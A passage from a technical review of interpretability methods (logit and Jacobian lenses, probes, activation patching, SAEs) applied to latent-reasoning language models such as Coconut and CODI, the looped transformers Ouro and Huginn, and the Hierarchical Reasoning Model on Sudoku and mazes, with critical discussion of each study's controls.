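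With ten tokens at each position, a program might find almost any solution by accident. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. The program found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases, so it doesn't find every solution it looks for. However, solutions to other problems contain other numbers, so they benefit less from the rule that lets the program use numbers in the question. A stricter test would look for a wrong solution made from the problem's own numbers, such as 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 + 2 = 17 for the team problem. When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution in 24–36% of cases, although a wrong one was usually encoded more strongly.

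A second program works without being given the solution. It takes the most likely whole number at each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If a vector shows 16, the model may have computed 8 × 2 or 8 + 8. Changing the 2 in the question to a 3 distinguishes them, because the product becomes 24 while the sum stays at 16. The program runs three such tests on each step. In Coconut on GPT-2, it found a full solution for 93% of correct answers if one test per step had to succeed, and for 67% if all three did. For wrong answers the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. If the program finds no solution, a user could treat that as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

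These changes to the question give much better evidence than a list of decoded tokens, because they show that the number in the vector depends on the right inputs. They don't show that the answer depends on the number, because they don't change the vector directly. Testing that requires patching the vector, as in the experiment with same-value and different-value averages.

Aswal and colleagues counted how often decoded tokens matched an intermediate result in the written solution. The pause-token model matched more often overall than CODI, although it computes at its extra positions without feeding anything back. Finding intermediate values in CODI therefore doesn't show that the feedback produced them. In every model, the order of the steps also matched the written solution less and less at later positions, which counts against the idea that each vector simply represents the next written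 step.

### Readability learned from written solutions

These findings all come from models that learned from step-by-step solutions in words and numbers. The vectors may be readable because the models learned to compress text. If so, the findings reflect the training more than reasoning in vectors in general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility and warn that the logit lens may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

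There is direct evidence that training on written steps makes the intermediate values readable. Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's loss on chains of 31 steps. Without the term that aligns the two modes, the last intermediate values could still be decoded. When they also removed the training on written steps, the values could no longer be decoded. This would be much stronger evidence if the model had still solved the task, but it may have failed to learn it. The controls of Aswal and colleagues also support the claim. Their pause-token model shares Coconut's training on written steps but not its feedback, and its positions were readable too. An untrained GPT-2 showed almost nothing.

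SIM-CoT, which *INTACT* describes alongside Coconut and CODI, ties latent steps to text even more closely by training each step with an additional decoder. Decoding a step from such a model mostly confirms that this training worked.

The other limitation is model size. The closest analyses used models with three layers, GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.2 with about a billion. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama, the share of solutions they could verify changed by at most 8 percentage points in CODI but fell by up to 49 points in Coconut. Chang and colleagues evaluated models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear map can turn latent vectors into something close to the activations at the end of written steps, raising cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unchanged vectors. This is what one would expect of a model that had learned to compress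 written steps, so the larger scale doesn't resolve the objection.

The objection applies most strongly to the logit lens, which depends on vectors staying close to the model's vocabulary. Probes and patches don't depend on this, and the patches on the team problem are still good evidence that this particular CODI model uses the numbers 8 and 16. But researchers still have to guess which values the model computes in order to choose labels for a probe or pairs of prompts for a patch. So far they have based that guess on the written solution, and they would need a different one for a model that solved the problem another way.

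Reinforcement learning could move a model away from its written examples, since it rewards results regardless of the steps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that earlier causal studies covered only mathematics and logic and never compared a model before and after such training. It trains a chess model first on a staged curriculum like Coconut's and then with reinforcement learning, to test whether the model still relies on its vectors afterwards.

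## Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times at the same position before it predicts the next token. Coconut and CODI instead feed each latent vector back in at a new position. The looped transformer's recurrence goes through depth, whereas Mamba's goes from token to token. Looping adds computation without adding weights or text, but a layer number no longer identifies a single activation.

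### Ouro and Huginn

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* sorts most looped language models into two families, named after Ouro and Huginn. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers. The 2.6-billion-parameter version sends the token embeddings through 48 layers and then sends the result through the same 48 layers three more times. If F is the stack and h⁽ᵗ⁾ the activations after pass t, then

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

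During training, the model applies the output matrix after each of the four passes, so it learns to predict the next token from every pass. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the loss weights these predictions by a learned gate, which also determines when the model can stop early.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only four layers, its core. Two opening layers, the prelude, run once and produce a vector e at each position. Two closing layers, the coda, prepare the last state for the output matrix. In between, the core computes

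s⁽ᵗ⁾ = R(s⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e)

The starting state s⁽⁰⁾ is random noise, and each pass receives e again as input. Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, 32 on average. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) counts 32 passes as 132 layer applications. The training loss applies only to the output after the coda.

### A separate site for each pass

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, treat every run of a layer as a layer of its own. For Ouro, counting from zero, the numbering is

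site = 48 × pass + layer

Layer 12 thus becomes sites 12, 60, 108 and 156. This "virtual unrolling" turns Ouro into an ordinary 192-layer transformer in which some layers share weights, so existing tools can run on it.

Without this step, ordinary recording code silently loses data. It attaches a function to layer 12 and saves the output under that layer's name. In Ouro, the function runs four times and each result overwrites the one before, so only the fourth pass is kept. A probe trained on the saved activations would therefore give no information about the first three passes. Patching code can go wrong in the opposite way, because a function that replaces layer 12's output will do so in all four passes unless it counts them.

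The keys and values stored for earlier tokens also differ between passes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) cites a test in which Ouro-1.4B kept the keys and values from only one pass. Keeping those from the last pass barely lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while keeping those from the first pass lowered it from 78.9% to 18.7%.

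### Two lenses, one activation

If Huginn uses its passes as reasoning steps, the intermediate result 6 should become readable before the answer 7 on a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They made Huginn answer immediately, ran it for 16 passes, and decoded its activations with the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens first sends the activation through the two coda layers, as Huginn does with its final state. The table gives the top five tokens in one example.

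| Activation | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After core layer 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After core layer 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

A researcher who used only the logit lens would conclude that layer 4 contains nothing about arithmetic, and one who used only the coda lens would conclude the same about layer 1. In normal use the coda receives only the output of layer 4, so it isn't surprising that the coda lens reads other layers poorly. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 has an unusual format because its output has to work as input to both the coda and the next pass.

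For the main test, Lu and colleagues used each lens where it worked best, on 67 problems that Huginn had solved. The final answer and the intermediate result both rose in the ranking within the first few passes, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples the two changed places around the sixth pass, but Lu and colleagues do not explain why. They found no delay of the kind that step-by-step reasoning would produce.

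More passes also did little for Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K. Without written steps, accuracy rose from 3.1% at 4 passes to 4.9% at 32, and was 4.6% at 256. With written steps and 64 passes, it was 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. So in this model extra passes don't replace written reasoning. These results don't show how Huginn solves the small sums it gets right, and Lu and colleagues say their lenses may have missed a subtler process.

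### Looped models with known steps

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on a task where every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists the arrows of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model has to follow them from a given node for a given number of hops. The training loss never covered the intermediate nodes.

Linear probes were trained after every layer, and the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels was subtracted from theirs. In a model that runs four layers eight times, the nodes became decodable one after another, at roughly one per pass. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed the task at the same learning rate. At a lower rate it usually succeeded, but on four-hop questions only the starting node was decodable in the first 25 layers, and then all the remaining nodes became decodable within five layers. Depth alone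 therefore doesn't make the nodes decodable one at a time.

Results from these models also suggest why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. The logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of passes, while the probes decoded every hop in most runs on four-hop questions. A probe might likewise find intermediate results in Huginn that the lenses missed. But Huginn was trained on ordinary text with a varying number of passes, so it may not have learned to work hop by hop.

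To test whether later passes use the intermediate node, Sesodia and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, patching after the second pass made the model always give the other prompt's answer. The later passes clearly depend on the patched activations, but less clearly on the intermediate node, since the patch may also have copied the starting node. In a stricter test, they patched in activations from a prompt with a different cycle. If the patch carried only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the arrows in its own prompt, but it did so in just one of five runs.

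The same pass also doesn't always correspond to the same step of the computation. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a two-layer block that ran eight times usually moved one node per pass on some inputs and two on others. A probe trained on the third pass to detect "the third node" would therefore read activations from the wrong step in some examples.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens translates an activation before decoding it, with a matrix J that describes how a small change at site v alters the activation at a later target site t:

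J = average over many texts of ∂hₜ/∂hᵥ

logits = W_U J hᵥ

The lens also gives each token a direction, Jᵀu scaled to length 1, where u is the token's row in the output matrix. Moving the activation in this direction raises the token's score in the lens's reading faster than moving it in any other, so researchers can use the direction to add, remove or swap a concept.

The lens averages effects over texts, which limits how many layers it can span. Suppose a number in the activation raises the target by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is 0, so the lens misses it even though it matters in every text. With more layers between site and target, the effect depends more on the text, so more of it cancels.

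In an ordinary transformer, Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers where the readings make sense and edits along the directions change the answer. They compared it to the "global workspace" of cognitive science, a limited store whose contents are available to many processes at once. Wang and Reid looked for such a band in two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn (with 16 passes), and in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

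### "Italy" at Ouro's loop boundary

Wang and Reid first used a lens that targeted Ouro's final layer. It produced only punctuation for the first three passes, making it look as if the model did nothing there. They then fitted a separate lens for the end of each pass and gave Ouro the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first pass, these lenses decoded the middle layers as boots and footwear. From the second pass on, they decoded them as "Italy", a word that isn't in the prompt.

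Next, they checked whether the averaged linear map could carry "Italy" from one site to another when both sites contained it.

| Route | Layers crossed | Overall match (cosine) | "Italy" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one pass | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, second pass to third | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map for Qwen carried the concept over a similar distance despite a worse overall match, so distance alone can't explain the failure. Wang and Reid attribute it to Ouro's training. In their account, the model converts its result into the format that the output matrix reads by the end of each pass, and the next pass converts it back in a non-linear way. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) supports this account. It applied the logit lens at every layer of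 Ouro-1.4B and found that the lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell and then rose again within the later passes, as one would expect if early layers undo the token format and late layers restore it.

Wang and Reid describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary, which claims more than they showed. Ouro doesn't feed its input in again, so any information the third pass uses to reach "Italy" must be in the activations at the end of the second. The concept does lose its linear format. The table is also based on a single riddle.

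### Huginn's range of two passes

In Huginn, no lens works well over more than about two passes. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the lens aimed at the end of pass 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in passes 2 and 3. The lens for pass 8 did so in pass 7, the one for pass 12 in passes 10 and 11, and the last one in passes 14 and 15. Together, the lenses show that the answer is present from the second or third pass onwards, though any one of them alone would suggest that it appears only briefly at a particular depth.

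The spacing of the lenses can also create a false trend. With four lenses, concepts seemed to accumulate over successive passes because later sites happened to lie closer to a target. When Wang and Reid added twelve more lenses, so that every site was within one pass of its target, the trend became a plateau.

The answer persists because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the input embedding e, which is fed in at every pass. Removing e from pass 8 onward worsened the answer's median rank from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about chance. Replacing e with that of another prompt made the model give the other prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the switch came as late as pass 12. So when a researcher patches only the state, e brings the original information back in.

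### Edits that later passes undo

Wang and Reid then swapped intermediate concepts that a model needs to reach an answer, such as one country for another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. A window is the stretch of Huginn's layers that one lens covers.

| Model | Where they edited | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro | passes 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
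| Ouro | pass 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | pass 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | pass 4 only | 25% |
| Ouro | passes 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 7% |
| Huginn | last three windows | 13% |
| Huginn | last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | second-to-last window only | 3% |

In Ouro, an edit has to cover every remaining pass to reach its full effect. Wang and Reid ranked both answers at the end of each pass and found that single-pass edits fail for different reasons. After failed edits to pass 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7, but the later passes rebuilt the old answer, which returned to first place by the end of pass 4 while the new one fell to 44. An edit to pass 4 has no later pass to undo it, but the old answer is already in first place by then, and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11. The result for double strength shows that a stronger edit does not solve the problem.

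The opposite is true of Huginn, where editing the last window has as much effect as editing all three. Its scores are low partly because the model is weak at these questions, answering only 44% correctly without any edit.

### One direction or ten

Wang and Reid first ablated the direction for the concept that a question is about, only in Ouro's second pass, and all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. They then ablated the ten directions that together best reconstructed the activation at each site. The table shows how many of the 42 answers remained correct.

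| Ablated in Ouro | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 2 only | 42 | 6 |
| Passes 2, 3 and 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Control, passes 2, 3 and 4 | 42 | 37 |

The controls removed either the direction of an unrelated word or ten random token directions. They matter because looped models may be fragile in general. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found fully looped models less robust to interventions on their layers than models that had grown deeper during training. Since most answers survived when ten random directions were removed, general fragility can't explain the drop to 6.

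The first result alone would have suggested that Ouro's second pass doesn't matter for these answers. The second shows that the pass does matter, but not that it matters because of the *concept*. The ten directions capture whatever is most prominent at each site, which may include the topic, the type of question and the answer itself. In Huginn, the null result for the second-to-last window held up with more directions, and 27 of 28 answers survived.

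### Steering a report and planting a concept

Two further experiments were similar but gave opposite results in Huginn. In the first, just before the model named a concept it had worked out, Wang and Reid swapped in another. The new concept was among Huginn's top five next tokens in 124 of 126 cases (98%), compared with 80% in Ouro and 69% in Qwen. In the second, they added a concept that the model wasn't using and asked the model about it. None of the 97 concepts reached Huginn's top 100, and Qwen also failed, but Ouro ranked the added concept first 31% of the time.

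The strongest additions improved the median rank in Huginn from 40,666 to 16,258. Counting only successful reports would miss this effect. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which makes every pass end in a readable prediction. That is plausible, but Ouro and Huginn also differ in their data, their layout and the way the input enters, and the comparison has only one main model of each kind. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* changed Ouro's design into Huginn's, one feature at a time, to compare performance. Repeating the two experiments on such a series of models would show which feature matters.

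### When the instrument causes the null

A measurement can reflect the lens instead of the model. Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words and counted how many the lens could find. It found 0.7 words in Qwen, 1.8 in Huginn and 2.4 in Ouro, so Qwen appeared to remember least despite having ten times as many parameters. A different readout of the same activations at least doubled all three numbers. Even with unlimited data, the Jacobian lens would also miss words that the model is storing for later but that don't affect the current prediction, because it is built from effects on the output.

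The same caution applies to linear probes, patching and SAEs. A linear probe can fail because it is applied to the wrong pass, or because examples in the same pass have reached different steps. A patch can fail because a later pass rebuilds the original, because the input is injected again, or because the edit covers too few directions. A missing SAE feature may mean only that the dictionary was trained on activations from a pass in which the concept wasn't yet active. A null result is informative if the same tool succeeds in a comparable case where the answer is known. The "Italy" test meets this standard because "Italy" was readable at both ends and the same kind of map had transferred it successfully elsewhere.

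### Tools trained on one pass

Blayney and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every layer of every pass, so their study doesn't test whether one probe can serve several passes, but it does show where reuse is likely to work. In Huginn, probe accuracy on science questions rose for about ten passes and then levelled off. Each of the four core layers settled towards its own fixed activation, so the state repeats the same cycle on each pass. This fits the regular swings that Lu and colleagues saw from layer to layer. A probe trained on a late pass should therefore work at the same layer on the next pass, though not necessarily at a neighbouring layer. Ouro's activations never settled, and when it ran for more passes than in training, its attention patterns drifted from their usual form.

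Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, also probed Huginn pass by pass, and reports that probe accuracy rises about twice as steeply across passes as across layers. But by the paper's formula, both fitted curves rise most of the way within a twentieth of a step. The measurements are a whole step apart, which is too coarse to show which curve is steeper.

Kirin directly tested whether probes trained on one pass work on another. The probes ranked several answers to the same question by quality, using activations from a version of Ouro-2.6B. At layer 8, the top-ranked answer was among the best in 40% of cases in the first pass, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Probes trained on the second or third pass worked on the fourth with no measurable loss, but those trained on the first did 11 to 21 points worse on the fourth than a probe trained on it.

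When Kirin applied probes trained on the fourth pass to the first, they scored within 2 points of probes trained on the first pass at layers 16 and 24, and 5 points lower at layer 8. The direction is therefore largely the same in all passes. The signal is probably weak in the first pass, so a probe trained there estimates the direction badly. Testing only first-pass probes on later passes would have wrongly suggested that the first pass uses a different format.

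The evidence covers only one property and one family of models. Kirin couldn't explain why probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, which is above chance. In Huginn, a probe trained on the first pass scored 9 points lower on the eighth pass than a probe trained on the eighth, and Kirin didn't test beyond eight passes. Steering Ouro along the probes' directions didn't improve its answers.

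Kirin's result is compatible with the failure to carry "Italy" across the boundary, because a reused probe needs the same format to recur in each pass, regardless of how the information got there. Ouro could convert a concept into tokens at the end of one pass and rebuild it along the same direction in the next. The Jacobian lenses also suggest that formats recur. Two lenses fitted to different passes of Huginn were almost identical (a cosine of 0.9991) when their sites were equally far from their targets, but the cosine was only 0.43 when they were one pass out of step. For Ouro, the cosine at equal distances was 0.885. A lens can therefore be used on several passes, as long as its target moves with it.

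None of these studies trained an SAE. The closest substitute is the method that supplied the ten directions for ablation. It reconstructs an activation from a few of the lens's token directions. With 50 directions, it explained only 21.5% of the variance in Ouro and 10.2% in Huginn. Its dictionary comes from the vocabulary, so these figures don't predict how well a learned dictionary would do.

To find out whether an SAE transfers between passes, researchers could train one on a single pass and compare its error on the other passes with that of SAEs trained on those passes, using several seeds. They should check the last pass separately, because in the looped models of *Loop-μP* (2026), the updates from any two passes pointed partly in the same direction unless one of them was the last. Massive activations make the top-ranked features of many SAEs depend on the random seed. Blayney and colleagues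 think Huginn's repeated normalisation suppresses these activations, so its top-ranked SAE features might depend less on the seed than those of an ordinary transformer.

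## All three techniques on one recurrent puzzle solver

The studies of Ouro and Huginn used no SAEs. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applied probes, patching and SAEs to another recurrent network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The three techniques gave conflicting evidence about how HRM solves puzzles. HRM has 27 million parameters and, according to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), learned from about 1,000 examples without pretraining on text. It reads a puzzle grid and outputs a completed one. In Sudoku it fills in the missing digits, and in 30-by-30 mazes it marks a route from start to goal.

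### A fast state and a slow state

For every cell of the grid, HRM keeps two vectors of 512 numbers, one in a fast state z_L and one in a slow state z_H. Two modules, f_L and f_H, each with four transformer layers, update them:

fast: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

slow: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, and the arrow means that the new value replaces the old one. Each segment has two rounds, and in each round the fast module runs twice and then the slow module runs once. After these six updates, HRM reads its prediction from the slow state. Rodrigues and Kang always ran 16 segments, for a total of 64 fast and 32 slow updates. As in Huginn, the input enters repeatedly, but it reaches the slow state only through the fast one.

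### Which state holds the solution

Rodrigues and Kang either set each state to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from another puzzle. The table gives the change in percentage points, with segments counted from 0 to 15. For Sudoku, the measure is the share of all 81 cells that are correct, which was about 80% without intervention. For mazes, it is the share of outputs with a valid path, which was above 90% without intervention.

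| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in all segments | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in one segment (slow: the last) | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| State from another puzzle, segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| State from another puzzle, segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

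The patches on Sudoku are the clearest result. Patching the slow state in the last segment left 11.6% of cells correct, close to the one in nine that two unrelated solutions share by chance. Random digits would score the same, but Rodrigues and Kang found that the output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the original clues. The patch in segment 4 is more informative, because HRM reads its answer from the slow state, so a late patch is bound to change the answer. After the segment 4 patch, HRM still receives the original puzzle at every fast update but doesn't return to it, whereas in Huginn the repeated input brought the original answer back.

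Zeroing is harder to interpret. Rodrigues and Kang found the same loss on Sudoku whether they zeroed the fast state or the slow state throughout. On both Sudoku and mazes, zeroing the slow state only in the last segment did more damage than zeroing it in all 16. Lost information alone can't explain this, since zeroing all 16 segments includes zeroing the last. Part of the damage probably comes from combining a zeroed slow state with a fast state that had been computed with a nonzero one.

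Freezing a state, which means stopping its updates, avoids this problem because it keeps a vector that HRM produced itself. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered the Sudoku score by 9.1 points, and freezing it from segment 4 lowered the score by 2.0. Freezing the fast state made almost no difference. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that the slow state carries the developing Sudoku solution.

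On mazes, zeroing makes the slow state look more important, and patching makes the fast state look more important. HRM may be able to rebuild a zeroed fast state from the slow state and the input, while a fast state patched in from another maze gives it a usable but wrong route. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path. Their evidence is weaker than for Sudoku, because a drop in valid paths doesn't show that HRM drew the other maze's route. HRM may instead have drawn an invalid mixture of the two routes.

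The choice of metric matters here too. Zeroing the slow state throughout eliminated a third of the valid paths, but it lowered the share of correct maze cells by only 0.8 points because most cells belong to the fixed layout.

### How far a disturbance spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested whether the slow state plans globally and the fast state works out local details, as their names suggest. They added noise to one cell's vector and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby, which in Sudoku meant within the same 3 × 3 box. In HRM, 37.4% of the change stayed in the box when they disturbed the slow state and 37.1% when they disturbed the fast one, compared with 11.1% by chance.

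The difference was larger in the Tiny Recursive Model, a successor to HRM that uses one small network for both roles. On mazes, 58.0% of a disturbance to the slow state stayed within one step along the path, compared with 3.2% for the fast state and 2.6% by chance. So the slow state's updates are at least as local as the fast state's. But in HRM on mazes, disturbances spread more widely when the slow state carried them into the next cycle, so local updates could still build up a global solution.

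These experiments measure changes in activations, not answers, and the noise itself may disrupt the model. They are evidence against a simple division between planning and detail, but they don't show what either state contains.

### Rule violations that a probe can read

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to predict whether the digit in a cell occurs more than once in its row, column or box. After the last segment, the probes on the slow state reached 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5% accuracy, and those on the fast state did about as well. The probes therefore don't reflect the difference that patching revealed between the two states.

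These accuracies are hard to judge because Rodrigues and Kang don't report how well a probe would do by always guessing the more common answer. Another probe was 82.5% accurate at predicting whether a cell was correct, but HRM got 81.8% of cells right in the ablation experiments, so always guessing "correct" would have scored about the same. The violation probes may have a similar problem if few cells break a rule by the end. The row probe's accuracy rose from 74.1% after the first segment to 88.3% after the last, but some of that gain could come from violations becoming rarer.

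The probes recovered the digit itself from the fast state with 90.9% accuracy, much better than guessing among the ten options, which include a blank. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, decoded both states directly into tokens and got a sensible grid only from the slow one. So a probe can find information in the fast state that direct decoding misses.

Rodrigues and Kang then ablated the probes' directions. On Sudoku and mazes, this had almost no effect, no more than ablating random directions did. They conclude that HRM doesn't necessarily depend on a direction just because a probe can read it, as amnesic probing had shown for BERT.

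HRM may still use information about rule violations, because the ablation formula removes only one direction out of 512, far fewer than amnesic probing removes. Probes trained on the same property with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, so several directions may predict the property about equally well, and ablating one would leave the others. In Ouro, ablating one direction had no effect, while ablating ten destroyed most answers.

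Some evidence suggests that a related model uses the rules. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) studied a recurrent transformer that uses the same weights to update a fast and a slow state. On average across five trained models, disrupting attention in the fast updates increased the number of rule violations per wrong cell. Ablating attention can detect use of the rules even when that use doesn't depend on any single direction.

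### Fifty features against fifty random ones

For the third technique, Rodrigues and Kang trained an SAE with 2,048 features on HRM's activations. They encoded an activation, set either the 50 most strongly active features or 50 random ones to zero, decoded the rest and let HRM continue. The table gives the change in percentage points, including on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids.

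| Model and task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Released model, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| Fine-tuned model, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Retrained with the usual gradient, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Retrained with a fuller gradient, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The last two rows test one possible cause. HRM's usual training computes gradients through only the final fast update and the final slow update of each segment. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that this shortcut might keep localised features from forming, so they trained another model with backpropagation through time, which computes gradients through every update in a segment. They still cut the gradient between segments. The loss became much larger, but the top features again mattered no more than random ones.

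Rodrigues and Kang infer that HRM's computation is spread across the state and doesn't depend on a small set of features. To support this, they need a run that reconstructs the state without removing any features, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one. Without it, the published comparison can't separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of removing features. If reconstruction alone lowers the Sudoku score by 3.4 points, removing the top 50 features lowers it by only about 0.2 more, and removing the random ones lowers it no further. If reconstruction doesn't lower the score, removing features accounts for the whole drop.

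Several details suggest that reconstruction error is a large part of the effect. On ARC-AGI-2, removing either set *improved* accuracy by almost the same amount. In the model trained with the fuller gradient, the two losses differ by 0.01 points, or one or two cells out of the 16,200 in 200 puzzles. The results for different numbers of removed features on Sudoku are also strange:

| Features removed | Strongest | Random |
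|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

Removing the top 32 features did over three times as much damage as removing the top 50, although the top 50 should include the top 32. The random sets show the same jump, so the cause is probably something that affected both the top and random sets, such as a difference in the SAE or its reconstruction error between the 32-feature and 50-feature runs. With 16 features, removing the top set did significantly more damage than removing a random set, which is modest evidence that the effect is at least somewhat concentrated in the top features.

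The random sets may also have contained few working features. In the SAE that Rodrigues and Kang examined, 704 features were dead and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If they drew each set from the whole dictionary, about 44 of its 50 features would have done almost nothing. It would be surprising if removing the other six did as much damage as removing the 50 strongest features, unless most of the damage came from something other than the loss of those features.

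Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original activation, as in the usual steering formula, would avoid this problem.

### Large features and important features

Even with that correction, the test's ranking would be questionable because it is based on the size of each feature's activations, not on the feature's effect on the output. A feature might activate strongly in every puzzle and never change the answer, while a weakly active one might determine which of two digits the model outputs. Rodrigues and Kang suggest ranking by attribution in future work.

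Miyanishi and Morimura ranked SAE features by the effect of ablating them. One high-ranking feature in HRM acted mainly on a pair of maze corridors, and another on a pair of Sudoku boxes. These were their clearest examples, and many other high-impact features matched a corridor or box less well. The examples show that some features affect recognisable places, but not that a small set of features accounts for most of HRM's computation.

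Rodrigues and Kang also looked for features that represent a single Sudoku concept. They required a feature's correlation with its best concept to be more than twice its correlation with any other, and none passed. But this test is almost impossible to pass for a feature that represents "this digit breaks a rule". Their probes for row, column and box violations had nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, so such a feature would probably correlate with all three. The feature that best matched box violations had a correlation of 0.41 with them and 0.40 with its next-best concept. It failed the test but may still represent conflicts in general.

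### Whether recurrence is to blame

Rodrigues and Kang suggest that representations may be more spread out in HRM than in ordinary language models, perhaps because one state has to hold the clues, the constraints and the developing solution. In the conference abstract of *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, they go further and write that standard interpretability tools "fail to understand HRM". But they didn't run the SAE test on an ordinary transformer. If the top and random features were equally important in that model too, recurrence wouldn't explain the result.

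They did train other networks on Sudoku, but compared only their performance. An ordinary transformer solved at most 0.4% of the puzzles, while a recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. Each score is from the best of several checkpoints, chosen on the same 500 puzzles, so the small lead over HRM is uncertain. The larger gap between the recurrent and ordinary transformers is good evidence that recurrence helps with this task. HRM's separation into two modules seems less important. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single two-layer network, solved 87.4%.

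The ordinary transformer from this comparison would be a poor control for the SAEs because it solves hardly any puzzles. A better candidate is the eight-layer transformer in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), which learned to solve Sudoku by writing out its moves. Its vectors have 576 numbers, close to HRM's 512. Researchers could also run the test on the recurrent transformer with a single state to see whether having two states matters. Each comparison would need the usual controls for SAEs.

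### Solutions that HRM falls into

Another explanation for weak ablations is that HRM corrects small changes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studies HRM's fixed points, which are states that a further segment leaves unchanged. Some correspond to the correct solution and others to a wrong one. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many states around a correct and a wrong fixed point, and the state moved towards whichever was closer. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the correct point, but otherwise it stayed stuck for many segments or for good.

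This fits the patching results on Sudoku. Patching in the slow state from another puzzle may move HRM so close to a different solution that later segments keep it there. Ablating one probe direction may leave the state closest to the original fixed point, so later segments return it to that point. Measuring the output both right after the ablation and at the end would test this.

Ren and Liu treat each segment as a single update, so their results don't separate the fast state from the slow one. They also describe the fast state as restarting from the same vector in every segment, while Rodrigues and Kang describe both states as carried forward. If the fast state did restart, patching it between segments couldn't transfer the route from another maze.

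Ren and Liu call HRM's behaviour "guessing", partly because extra attempts help so much. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2% when they gave HRM nine versions of each puzzle with the digits renamed and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. It reached 96.9% when they also added votes from ten checkpoints and included easier puzzles in training. But a real search can also get stuck and benefit from a fresh start. Ren and Liu found that a wrong fixed point had fewer rule conflicts than the states around it. That would be expected if HRM searched for grids with few conflicts, though they say it is too early to conclude that it does.

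The stable states also depend on the kind of puzzle. On very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell missing, HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed with one blank cell. Adding easier puzzles to its training removed these failures. Findings about how HRM responds to ablations on hard puzzles may therefore not apply to easy ones.

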